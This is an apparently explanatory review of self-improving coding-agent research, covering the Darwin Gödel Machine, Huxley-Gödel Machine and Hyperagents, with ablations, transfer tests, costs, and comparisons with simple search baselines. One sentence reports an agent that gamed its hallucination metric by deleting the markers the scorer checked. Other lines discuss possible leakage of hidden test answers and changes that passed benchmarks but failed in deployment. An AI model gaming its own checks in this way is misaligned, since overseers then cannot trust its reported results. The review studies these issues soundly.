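| Version | Parent | Who edits the code | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Any agent in the archive, by weight | The parent | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the best parent | The highest scorer | The parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
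| Fixed meta agent | Any agent in the archive, by weight | The initial agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | The latest working agent | The parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive did worst, gaining three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. It replaces the current agent with any child that can edit code, however badly the child scores, so it is not a hill climber. It also can never return to an earlier agent. The 27-point gap on SWE-bench mostly shows that accepting every working change is dangerous without a way to undo it.

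The version that always chooses the best agent as the parent is a fairer comparison, and Zhang and colleagues designed it to copy Robeyns and colleagues' approach. It can ignore a bad child and return to the best agent so far, but it never builds on a weaker one. Its final score was 10.3 points below the full system's on SWE-bench and 8 points below on Polyglot. These gaps are the paper's most direct evidence that building on lower-scoring agents helps.

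The evidence is still thin. The 8-point gap on Polyglot is only four exercises out of 50. The full system's result there seems fairly stable, since three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. But Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs for the reduced versions, or for any version on SWE-bench. An unlucky run of the best-parent version could account for part of the gap.

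Robeyns and colleagues' result also suggests that an agent can improve a lot by always building on its best version. Their 53% is not directly comparable with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50.0%, because they used a different sample of tasks and started from a more elaborate agent, which already had several sub-agents and a second model that monitored it for signs of being stuck.

A version with a fixed meta agent tests whether self-improvement also makes agents better at improving other agents. The initial agent edits every parent, so better tools help later agents solve tasks but do not help them write the next version. This version improved quickly at first, then levelled off and ended 11 points behind the full system on SWE-bench. It also produced fewer agents that could edit code, 26 of 80 compared with 41 of 80 in the full system.

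This result supports the assumption that better coding agents are better at modifying themselves. The experiment comes close to the comparison that Chen, Zhu and Zheng ask for, in which an earlier and a later improver start from the same system with the same budget. Both versions started from the same agent and ran for 80 rounds, but their costs differed. The agents they were editing also diverged during the search, so the number of working children depends on more than the editor's skill. A cleaner test would give the initial and final agents the same codebases and proposed changes, and compare the results.

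Sakana AI goes further and says that better results on coding challenges mean the system has become better at improving itself. The ablation makes this plausible for these agents, but the paper calls it an assumption, and benchmark scores alone cannot establish it.

### Do the improvements transfer?

An agent that had only adapted to its model or test tasks would lose its advantage with other models or tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by running both the initial and best agents with other models.

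| Benchmark | New model | Initial agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The SWE-bench improvements transferred well to a newer model. Switching from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not improve the initial agent's score, but it raised the best agent's by another 9.5 points. The initial agent's tools apparently limited the newer model's performance on these tasks.

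On Polyglot, changing the model shrank the best agent's advantage to just over one point, or about three exercises out of 225. Such a small gain is weak evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, though Zhang and colleagues interpret these results as further support for that claim. Most of the improvements the search found on Polyglot seem specific to o3-mini. Eighty rounds of search also raised the score slightly less than changing the model did. The initial agent scored 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the best agent scored 30.7% with o3-mini.

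Transfer between benchmarks was similarly uneven. The best agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the score of the agent developed on Polyglot. In the other direction, the Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the initial agent. One likely reason is that better file-editing tools improve scores more on SWE-bench than on Polyglot. These tools still help on Polyglot, but a search using its small exercises is less likely to produce them.

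Zhang and colleagues also ran a search using only Polyglot's Python exercises. The resulting agent did about as well on the other languages as an agent developed on all of them. The improvements were therefore not specific to Python, though they seem to have been specific to o3-mini.

### Cost and other limitations

One SWE-bench run of the full system took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The version with a fixed meta agent and the version without an archive cost about $10,000 each. All three ran for 80 rounds, but the full system produced more working agents to test, and its stronger agents were generally more expensive to run.

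The comparison therefore holds the number of rounds constant but not the budget. With another $12,000, the fixed-meta-agent version could have run for many more rounds, or run a second time and kept the better result. Zhang and colleagues argue that a system that keeps improving is preferable to a cheaper one that stops, and the fixed meta agent's early plateau gives this some support. However, they do not compare the two versions at equal cost. They also do not report the cost of the version that always picks the best parent, which is the most important comparison for judging the archive.

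Polyglot was much cheaper, at about $5 for 60 exercises, so several repeats of every version there would have been affordable.

Another concern is that o1 is given the benchmark's hidden tests during diagnosis. The agent does not have them when it solves a task, but o1 could pass on answers through the changes it suggests. Its prompt asks for only general improvements, and Zhang and colleagues found no sign of solutions written for particular tests when they inspected the logs and code changes by hand. The SWE-bench agent's score on Polyglot also makes large-scale cheating unlikely, because answers to Django issues would not help with Polyglot exercises. Still, the SWE-bench score comes partly from tasks whose tests influenced the agent's design, so it is not a clean measure of performance on new problems.

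In a separate experiment on hallucinated tool use, one agent gamed its metric, getting a perfect score by removing the markers the scoring program relied on.

Zhang and colleagues kept the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive fixed because of their limited budget. The system can judge a change to an agent with one set of benchmark tasks, but to judge a change to those rules, it would need to run many rounds of search and see whether better agents resulted. The researchers estimate that this could take exponentially more computation.

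### What has happened since

Current models score far higher on SWE-bench than the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard dated 1 September, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. All three used Mini-SWE-agent, a small general-purpose scaffold. DeepSeek's model cost about $0.10 per task, versus almost $6 in the Darwin Gödel Machine's evaluations. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark.

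Some of these scores may come from memorised fixes, given OpenAI's audit findings. Even so, a simple scaffold can now solve nearly all of the tasks, whereas the search spent $22,000 to go from solving 20% of them to 50%. The benchmark can therefore show little further improvement from a better scaffold.

Zhang and colleagues expected simpler scaffolds to be enough for existing coding benchmarks as models improved. They argue that harder work will still require components that a model cannot absorb, such as external memory and several processes running in parallel. Scaffolds and test conditions still mattered in 2026. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, model scores rose significantly that February after Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits all at once, so the scaffold's share of the improvement is unclear.

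Zhang and colleagues released their code and experiment logs, which made it easier for other researchers to take up the approach, as some have. They warn in the repository that the program runs untrusted code written by a model, which could behave destructively. Work on direct successors, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, has focused on choosing better parents.

The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) places the Darwin Gödel Machine among many systems that change their code, tools, memory or model weights. One of them, described in *Live-SWE-agent* (2025), starts with a minimal scaffold and writes new tools while working on a task, without a long search before deployment. The survey reports that this raised its SWE-bench Verified score from 70.6% to 75.4%. The gain is much smaller than the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30 points, but this system started from a much higher score.

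*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) reuses the 50 tasks from Django and the documentation tool Sphinx that formed the second stage of the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench tests. Its main comparison uses 60 additional tasks from 11 repositories in SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of changes to existing codebases.

In 2026, Sakana AI set up a laboratory for recursive self-improvement and listed the Darwin Gödel Machine among the work it builds on. The company reports that its self-improving systems have made changes that passed benchmarks but failed in deployment, and it treats these failures as a central engineering problem.

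## Can the search learn which versions to build on, and improve its own improver?

The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents largely by their benchmark scores, but a high-scoring agent may have poor descendants. The later Huxley-Gödel Machine instead chooses parents by how well their descendants perform. The Darwin Gödel Machine also cannot improve the step that decides what each parent should change. DGM-Hyperagents, another later system, lets agents rewrite that step.

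### Judging an agent by its descendants

In biology, a clade is a common ancestor together with all its descendants. Mammals are one example. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, borrow the idea from the biologist Julian Huxley and define an agent's clade-metaproductivity as

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′), over all a′ in the final clade of a ]

where U(a′) is the share of all tasks that agent a′ would solve. The final clade contains a and every descendant it has when the budget runs out, and E averages over the ways the search might go. In words, the quantity is how good the best agent in this branch can be expected to be at the end. The formula assumes that the system can identify the best agent. In the general definition, the system takes whichever agent in the clade its final selection rule ranks first.

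Nobody can know this value in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the test results so far:

estimate(a) = S / (S + F)

Here S is the total number of tests that the agents in a's current clade have passed, and F is the total number they have failed.

Suppose three agents have each attempted 20 tasks. Each agent has four children, which have also attempted 20 tasks each and have no children yet. The last two columns show how often each system would pick each agent if it chose only among these three.

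| Agent | Own tests passed | Children's tests passed | Whole clade | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 of 20 (60%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 36% | 49% | under 1% |
| Q | 10 of 20 (50%) | 36 of 80 (45%) | 46% | 33% | 20% |
| R | 8 of 20 (40%) | 44 of 80 (55%) | 52% | 18% | 80% |

P has the best score but the weakest children. A system that always builds on the top scorer would keep choosing P until another agent scores above 60%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would choose P about half the time, because all three agents have the same number of children and so its choice depends only on their own scores. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose R, whose children have improved on it.

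Pooling also reduces the effect of luck. If an agent solves half of all tasks, its measured score has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points with 20 tests and 5 points with 100.

The estimate can differ from the true clade-metaproductivity. P's clade includes P, so its clade-metaproductivity cannot be lower than P's own success rate, but the estimate of 36% is. This does little harm when choosing a parent, because the archive keeps P anyway and a new child is useful only if it or its descendants turn out better. A more serious problem is that the estimate is an average, while the definition uses a maximum. An agent with one excellent descendant and nine poor ones has high clade-metaproductivity but may get a low estimate. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by giving more tests to agents that do well, which pulls the average towards the best ones.

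### Choosing between new agents and more tests

The Huxley-Gödel Machine picks parents by Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing among options with uncertain payoffs. For each agent, it draws a random number from a probability distribution over the clade's success rate, then picks the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is

Beta(τ(1 + S), τ(1 + F))

which is wide when the clade has few tests and narrow when it has many. An agent with little evidence therefore gets a high draw now and then, and the search gives it a chance. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It starts at 1 and reaches 2 halfway through, which has the same effect as doubling the evidence. Late in the search, the choices therefore concentrate on the clades with the best records.

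The Darwin Gödel Machine tests every child immediately after creating it, and runs a tenth task even if the child failed the first nine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine separates creating from testing. At each step, it either creates one child or runs one agent on one task. It creates a child whenever N^0.6 is at least the number of agents in the archive, where N is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents, or roughly 15 tests per agent on average. It also uses Thompson sampling to choose which agent to test next, but based on the agent's own results instead of its clade's.

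At the end, the system returns the agent with the highest pessimistic estimate, defined as the 1st percentile of its probable success rate. An agent that has solved 45 of 60 tasks ranks above one that has solved 3 of 3, because three successes are weak evidence.

Separating the two decisions lets the system run many steps in parallel, but this introduces a small bias. Agents finish easy tasks sooner than hard ones, so an agent that has completed few tasks looks better than it is. Wang and colleagues saw many agents succeed on their first ten completed tasks, after which their success rates dropped quickly. The bias had almost disappeared after 50 tasks.

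### Does this reproduce the Gödel machine?

Wang and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, prove a theorem that connects their measure to his original design. Their Theorem 1 states that access to an oracle for clade-metaproductivity, meaning a source that always gives its true value, is sufficient to implement a Gödel machine. The theorem holds in a simplified setting with six assumptions:

| Assumption of Theorem 1 | Original Gödel machine |
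|---|---|
| Only the final agent's utility counts | Reward arrives throughout the machine's life |
| Trials are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it runs or what happened before | The machine has one life and cannot repeat it |
| The axioms are complete and include full knowledge of the utility function | The machine may be unable to prove that a useful rewrite is useful |
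| The budget is finite and known | The length of the machine's life may be unknown |
| Proofs use none of the budget | Proof search takes time that could earn reward |
| Every self-modification costs exactly one unit | Rewrites take varying amounts of time |

In this setting, the machine sees a parent, one child and the remaining budget. It either accepts the child as the next parent or keeps the old one, and it keeps the old one if they tie. When the budget runs out, it must return either the last parent or the last child.

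The proof relies on the fact that the machine can never go back to an agent it has replaced, so the agent it finally returns must belong to the clade of whichever agent it chooses now. The clade-metaproductivity of each option is therefore the expected utility of the final agent if the machine chooses that option. A machine that knows both values can pick the option with the larger one. A Gödel machine would otherwise have to make this comparison by proving its target theorem.

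The theorem links the two traditions in one narrow respect. It identifies the future value of a branch, rather than the present score of one agent, as the quantity a test-based system should try to estimate. But it avoids the main difficulties of the original design by assuming that proofs require no resources and that the axioms settle every question. It also does not establish how well a system performs when an estimate replaces the oracle, so it provides no guarantee for the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

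The theorem also covers a machine that keeps only one current agent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine keeps an archive, so its final agent can come from any branch. Wang and colleagues define global metaproductivity for this case as the expected utility of the agent selected from the whole final archive. They consider it too broad to estimate in practice and use the clade version instead.

### Results of the Huxley-Gödel Machine

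To check whether scores predict good descendants, Wang and colleagues took each system's finished search tree and correlated the measure used to choose parents with the best score among each agent's descendants. Robeyns and colleagues' system and the Darwin Gödel Machine use the agent's own score as this measure. For the clade estimate, Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own tests and the entire branch containing its best descendant, because including them would have revealed the score being predicted. The weighted correlations give more weight to agents whose predictions rest on more tests.

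| System | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robeyns and colleagues' agent | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

All the correlations are positive, so an agent's own score carries some information about its descendants. The clade estimate predicts better in every column, though only slightly in the unweighted SWE-bench comparison. However, each system was predicting results in its own tree, and some trees may be easier to predict than others.

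Wang and colleagues then gave all three systems the same initial agent and 800 task attempts. GPT-5 edited the agents in the SWE-bench runs, and the cheaper GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. Two open-weight Qwen models did the same jobs in the Polyglot runs.

| System | 60 SWE-bench tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| Robeyns and colleagues' agent | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
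| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine came first on both benchmarks, but its lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench is two tasks out of 60. Its saving in computing time is much larger, though this comes mostly from running steps in parallel, since every system that finished made the same number of attempts. The two machines also differ in both how they choose parents and how they schedule tests, so the comparison cannot show how much of the higher score comes from the clade estimate.

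In a larger run, the system used all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 8,000 attempts, and raised the score with GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues tested the resulting agent on SWE-bench Lite. The search had never used 207 of that benchmark's 300 tasks, because they do not appear in SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent and model | 207 unseen tasks | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent, GPT-5 mini | 34.8% | 44.0% |
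| SWE-agent (designed by people), GPT-5 mini | 39.6% | 47.6% |
| Evolved agent, GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 49.0% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.3% | 56.7% |
| Evolved agent, GPT-5 | 48.8% | 57.3% |

The evolved agent solved 11 more unseen tasks than its ancestor, which suggests that much of the improvement was general. It also kept working well with a larger model. Wang and colleagues call the result "human-level", meaning that the scaffold matches the best human-designed ones, not that the agent programs as well as a person. The scores are close enough to justify "level". With GPT-5, the agent solved one more unseen task than the top leaderboard entry, which used a different model. In the preprint, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) had put it one task behind the same entry.

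Other researchers have since changed different parts of the search. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), Group-Evolving Agents combine material from several branches in one modification, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves a reviewer alongside the coding agent to give it early feedback. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) defines metaproductivity as the rate at which a branch produces stronger descendants under its current improvement procedure, and applies the concept to the procedure itself.

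### Putting the improver inside the program

The Huxley-Gödel Machine still depends on the assumption that better task performance makes an agent better at modifying itself, which is hard to defend outside programming.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumption by making the improver editable. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent and a meta agent, and the meta agent can modify the whole program, including itself. The paper's system, DGM-Hyperagents, keeps the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and a similar rule for choosing parents, but drops the separate model that diagnosed failures and proposed improvements.

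The initial hyperagent is simple. Its task agent makes one call to a language model. Its meta agent has a shell, a file editor, the results of earlier tests and the number of rounds left, and its only instruction is to modify any part of the codebase.

A hyperagent can change its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and control flow, as well as how often it calls the model. The following parts stay fixed:

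- the foundation model
- the tasks and the program that scores them
- the number of rounds and the time limit for each round
- the rule for choosing parents, except in one separate trial

Zhang and colleagues ran every method five times and report medians, with 95% confidence intervals in the November 2026 version of the paper. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the more general system's score rose from 8.4% to 26.7% in 80 rounds, without a diagnosis prompt written for coding. The gain is similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's 16.5 points with the same models and number of rounds.

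They also ran the system for 100 rounds on two other kinds of task at once. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function that a learning algorithm uses to train a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on rewards for walking forward, but the final test required a reward for raising the robot's torso as high as possible.

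| Method | Paper review (95% interval) | Robot reward design (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
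| Full DGM-Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Existing solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Zhang and colleagues point out that the initial agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were not in the required format. Random guessing in the right format would do far better. A median of zero therefore mostly means that a method failed to fix the format, and is little evidence of how well its agents would judge papers.

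The results are clearer in robot reward design. Directly rewarding height teaches the robot to stand as tall as it can, which is a local optimum because jumping gets its torso higher. The full system almost always found rewards that made the robot jump, whereas the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often got stuck on rewards that made it stand.

The full system did significantly better than every other version of the search except the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, where the difference was not statistically significant in either domain. The results therefore support the claim that an editable improver can replace adapting the system to a new domain by hand, but they don't show that it does this better than a person.

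The agents also built tools for improving themselves, without being asked. One tool recorded scores across generations. Another stored notes on what had worked, and in one case these notes recorded that accuracy had dropped because a recent edit made the reviewer accept 94% of papers. The next version added explicit grounds for rejection.

### Testing the improver on its own

Better final agents do not prove that the meta agent improved, since the task agent changed too. Zhang and colleagues therefore moved evolved hyperagents to a new domain, the task of grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent, let it modify the task agent for 50 rounds, and measured how much the best resulting task agent improved on the starting one.

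They chose which hyperagents to transfer by a measure close to clade-metaproductivity. It takes each descendant's gain over the agent, multiplies it by 0.6 for every generation separating the two, and averages the results. A gain of 0.2 counts as 0.12 in a child and 0.072 in a grandchild.

The researchers then reset either the task agent or the meta agent to its initial version to see which part of a hyperagent was responsible.

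| Evolved part | Improvement in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

This is close to the comparison that Chen, Zhu and Zheng ask for. Runs with only an evolved meta agent and runs with neither part evolved start from the same task agent and last equally long, so they differ only in the improver. The evolved improver did much better every time. By contrast, meta agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine produced a median improvement of zero in the new domain.

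Two features of the test may inflate the margin. First, the initial task agent again scores zero because of its output format, so much of the gain may come from an improver that has learned to check the format. Paper review and mathematics grading both require the agent to read a long text and return a label, so that lesson would transfer easily. Second, the test counts rounds rather than computation, and an evolved meta agent may make more model calls per round.

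Another experiment let the meta agents keep changing after the transfer. After 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience scored 0.640 on mathematics grading and those without it scored 0.610, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier experience had clearly helped over 50 rounds, but with a longer search, the hyperagents without it nearly caught up.

### Letting agents choose the parents

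In a preliminary trial, Zhang and colleagues also let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which started as random choice. The scores below are averages over paper review and robot reward design.

| Rule for choosing parents | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 (0.407–0.432) |
| Editable, starting from random | 0.491 (0.387–0.512) |
| Fixed, designed by people | 0.532 (0.384–0.586) |

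None of the differences is statistically significant. But in every run, the agents replaced random choice within a few rounds with a version of the upper confidence bound, a well-known rule that adds a bonus to the score of options the search has tried less often. Later versions added bonuses for diversity and recency, and some increased exploration when progress stalled. Zhang and colleagues suspect this extra complexity made the rules too sensitive to work reliably.

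### Improving without a benchmark

A self-modifying agent can also learn from modifying itself. In *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026), an agent reads records of earlier self-modifications, including the reasoning, tool calls and resulting code changes. It then edits its own code, and the new version makes the next edit. No benchmark score guides the search, and a new version only has to pass a basic check that it runs.

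The search runs two lineages of agents for ten generations. One lineage looks for missing capabilities, and the other tries to get better at changing course when a plan fails. Each can read the other's latest record. One agent had trouble reading a long record, so a later version built a text-search tool with limited output. The final agents also used this tool on programming tasks.

Yang and colleagues used 120 tasks from SWE-bench Verified to test which parts of the method matter. One version of the search had no access to past records. Another froze the improver, so the initial agent made every edit.

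| Version | GPT-5.6, capability lineage | GPT-5.6, adaptive lineage | GPT-5.6, mean | DeepSeek V4, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| No past records | 75.0% | 73.3% | 74.2% | 83.8% |
| Frozen improver | 73.3% | 75.8% | 74.6% | 83.8% |
| Full method | 77.5% | 75.0% | 76.2% | 86.7% |

Removing the records lowered the mean score by 2.1 percentage points with the GPT models and 2.9 with the DeepSeek models. Freezing the improver lowered it by 1.7 and 2.9 points, respectively. However, the adaptive lineage with the GPT models did slightly better with a frozen improver.

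These effects are in the same direction as the *Hyperagents* results but much smaller. One task out of 120 is worth 0.8 points, so the largest average effect is between three and four tasks per lineage. Each figure also comes from a single search, and Yang and colleagues say further work should examine how consistent the gains are across independent searches. The smaller effects are plausible because their initial agent already had working tools, while the hyperagents began with almost nothing.

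### Has improvement been shown to accelerate?

An improver can get better while progress slows down. For progress to accelerate, each round has to add more than the one before, so the improver has to get better faster than the remaining problems get harder.

Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. Their experiments use fixed tasks and frozen models, and progress levels off within a few hundred rounds.

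*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) shows that a system can improve its improver and still make smaller gains each round. Starting from the same system with the same budget, the original improver added 4.9 points and the rewritten one added 7.2. Between the second and fifth rounds, the gain per round fell from 4.9 to 0.7 points without updates to the improver, and from 7.2 to 1.4 with them. Progress flattened out in both cases, but at a higher level with the updates.

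*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) proposes an "ignition test" of whether an agent found by the search can run the search better than the human-designed agent that found it. The experiment compared the two over 50 steps, with three runs each. The result was inconclusive, though the discovered agent was not obviously worse. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026), which trains a model on the combined work of several copies of itself, likewise leaves faster gains per cycle to future research.

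None of this shows that acceleration is impossible. A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, and the tasks an agent still fails are usually the hardest, so gains would tend to shrink even if the improver kept getting better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that using a fixed set of tasks may have caused the plateau in their own results. They propose generating new tasks as the agents improve, much as POET generates new obstacle courses for its walkers.

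## Is an archive worth its cost compared with simpler search?

A search with an archive uses some of its attempts on weak versions, leaving fewer for the best one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a simpler search would achieve with the same budget. Most direct comparisons come from a neighbouring field, in which language models evolve programs to solve a fixed problem.

### AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve

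The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), users typically give it a problem description, a simple initial program, and an evaluator that runs and scores each candidate. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and uses a language model to modify some of the better ones into new candidates, as Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that it can keep the population varied by using MAP-Elites or "islands", which are separate populations that evolve side by side.

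Some of its results are useful for AI development itself. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication, circuit design and compiler-generated code among its applications. Training a language model consists largely of matrix multiplication, so a faster routine makes the next model cheaper to train. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI, is designed to find good programs in fewer attempts. In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) applied it to training mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each input.

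Neither system rewrites itself. Finding a faster matrix-multiplication routine doesn't make AlphaEvolve better at choosing parents or writing modifications. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, a new version of the agent may write the next version.

Developers of evolutionary search systems often compare them only with one another. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports that its system beat ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, on 6 of 9 problems with matched budgets. Users can rely on such results to choose an evolutionary system, but not to judge whether a simpler search would work as well.

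### Two simple baselines

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared evolutionary systems with two much simpler methods. This challenge to ShinkaEvolve came partly from Sakana AI, the company that built it. Risi works there, and Gideoni did part of the work there as an intern.

Independent sampling gives a language model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. Conditioned sampling produces programs in generations of, for example, 20. After the first generation, the prompt includes three programs chosen at random from those that ran successfully in the previous generation, along with their scores. The method restarts after a set number of generations. It has no archive of parents and does not favour high-scoring programs as examples.

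| Task | Evolutionary system | Budget | Independent sampling equal or better | Conditioned sampling equal or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems | ShinkaEvolve | $20 each | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Machine-learning competitions | AIDE | 24 hours each | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Optimisation contests | ShinkaEvolve | 50 programs each | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

In a fourth domain, the task was to design scaffolds for answering competition mathematics questions. Independent sampling tested 50 scaffolds and did about as well as ShinkaEvolve, which tested about 60.

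Conditioned sampling was competitive in all three domains in the table. Independent sampling was clearly weaker in the machine-learning competitions and did worse on five of the nine mathematical problems. Building on earlier programs therefore seems to help in some domains. The benefit of using complex methods to choose those programs is more doubtful.

The mathematical comparison is not very precise. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 each time. Two of conditioned sampling's six successes were ties. However, they had adjusted some of ShinkaEvolve's settings in its favour, because it was not competitive at its default settings.

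None of the $20 searches came close to AlphaEvolve on one problem, finding the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so the gap is weak evidence about its search method.

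### Changing the search space

Gideoni and colleagues argue that the range of candidates a search can consider matters far more than the search method. In one problem, the candidates are functions built from a few polynomial terms, and the goal is to minimize a bound. The best bound before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523. AlphaEvolve lowered it to 0.3521, and so did ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods. The researchers then allowed eight terms instead of four and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482.

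People made that change, which the evolutionary systems could not have made because the evaluator fixes the form an answer may take. Gideoni and colleagues call this a "confined" form of open-endedness.

Hints in the prompt can matter as much as the choice of method. When the task was to pack 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii, ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing in all three runs with its usual expert hints, but in only one of three without them. The same hints made both simple methods worse. When each system uses its own prompt, differences in their results may therefore come from the prompts rather than the methods.

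### Hill climbing with large batches

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, object that these baselines don't consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any domain. But their own method, Hill Sampling, is also simple. It keeps one program at a time. In each round, a frozen language model writes 64 or 512 separate edits of that program, and the best edit replaces the current program if it scores at least as well.

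This is hill climbing, except that it accepts ties. The rule could therefore keep the logging edit from the earlier example, which left the score unchanged.

| Problem | Hill Sampling | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve, $20 | Conditioned sampling, $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63598 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.63590 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1095 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1178 |
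| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.38090 | 0.38092 | 0.3810 | 0.3812 |

Hill Sampling did better than conditioned sampling on two of these problems and worse on the third. But the columns come from separate experiments with different models and budgets. Beck and colleagues used a different open-weight model for each problem, while Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for their baselines. The circle-packing result took 14 rounds of 512 edits, or about 7,000 programs.

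Beck and colleagues also ran tests with three runs per method and the same number of model responses. Hill Sampling beat independent sampling on circle packing and the overlap problem, but the two methods did not differ significantly on sums and differences.

Adding features typical of archives to the search lowered performance on the overlap problem. This was true of editing several of the best programs instead of one, including random or deliberately different earlier programs, and running 64 separate subpopulations.

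These tests are the most direct evidence here against using an archive, but they cover only one problem, which Beck and colleagues chose because it needed the fewest rounds of improvement. In such a short search, a stepping stone has little time to lead to a better solution.

### Progress over the whole budget

A search that ends with the best program may have been behind for most of the run. Yang and Cao (2026), in *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research*, therefore average the best score so far over the whole budget:

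R̄ = (1/N) × [R(1) + R(2) + … + R(N)]

where R(n) is the best score after n evaluations. Suppose two searches each have 500 evaluations, stay at zero for a while and then jump to 0.8. One that jumps after 100 evaluations averages about 0.64, and one that jumps after 400 averages about 0.16.

Yang and Cao compared four kinds of search on 12 tasks that involved making a program run faster. Each search had 500 evaluations and up to 64 active candidates, and they ran each one three times per task with the same language model.

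- Greedy search runs 64 hill climbers side by side.
- Beam search expands the best current candidates and discards the rest.
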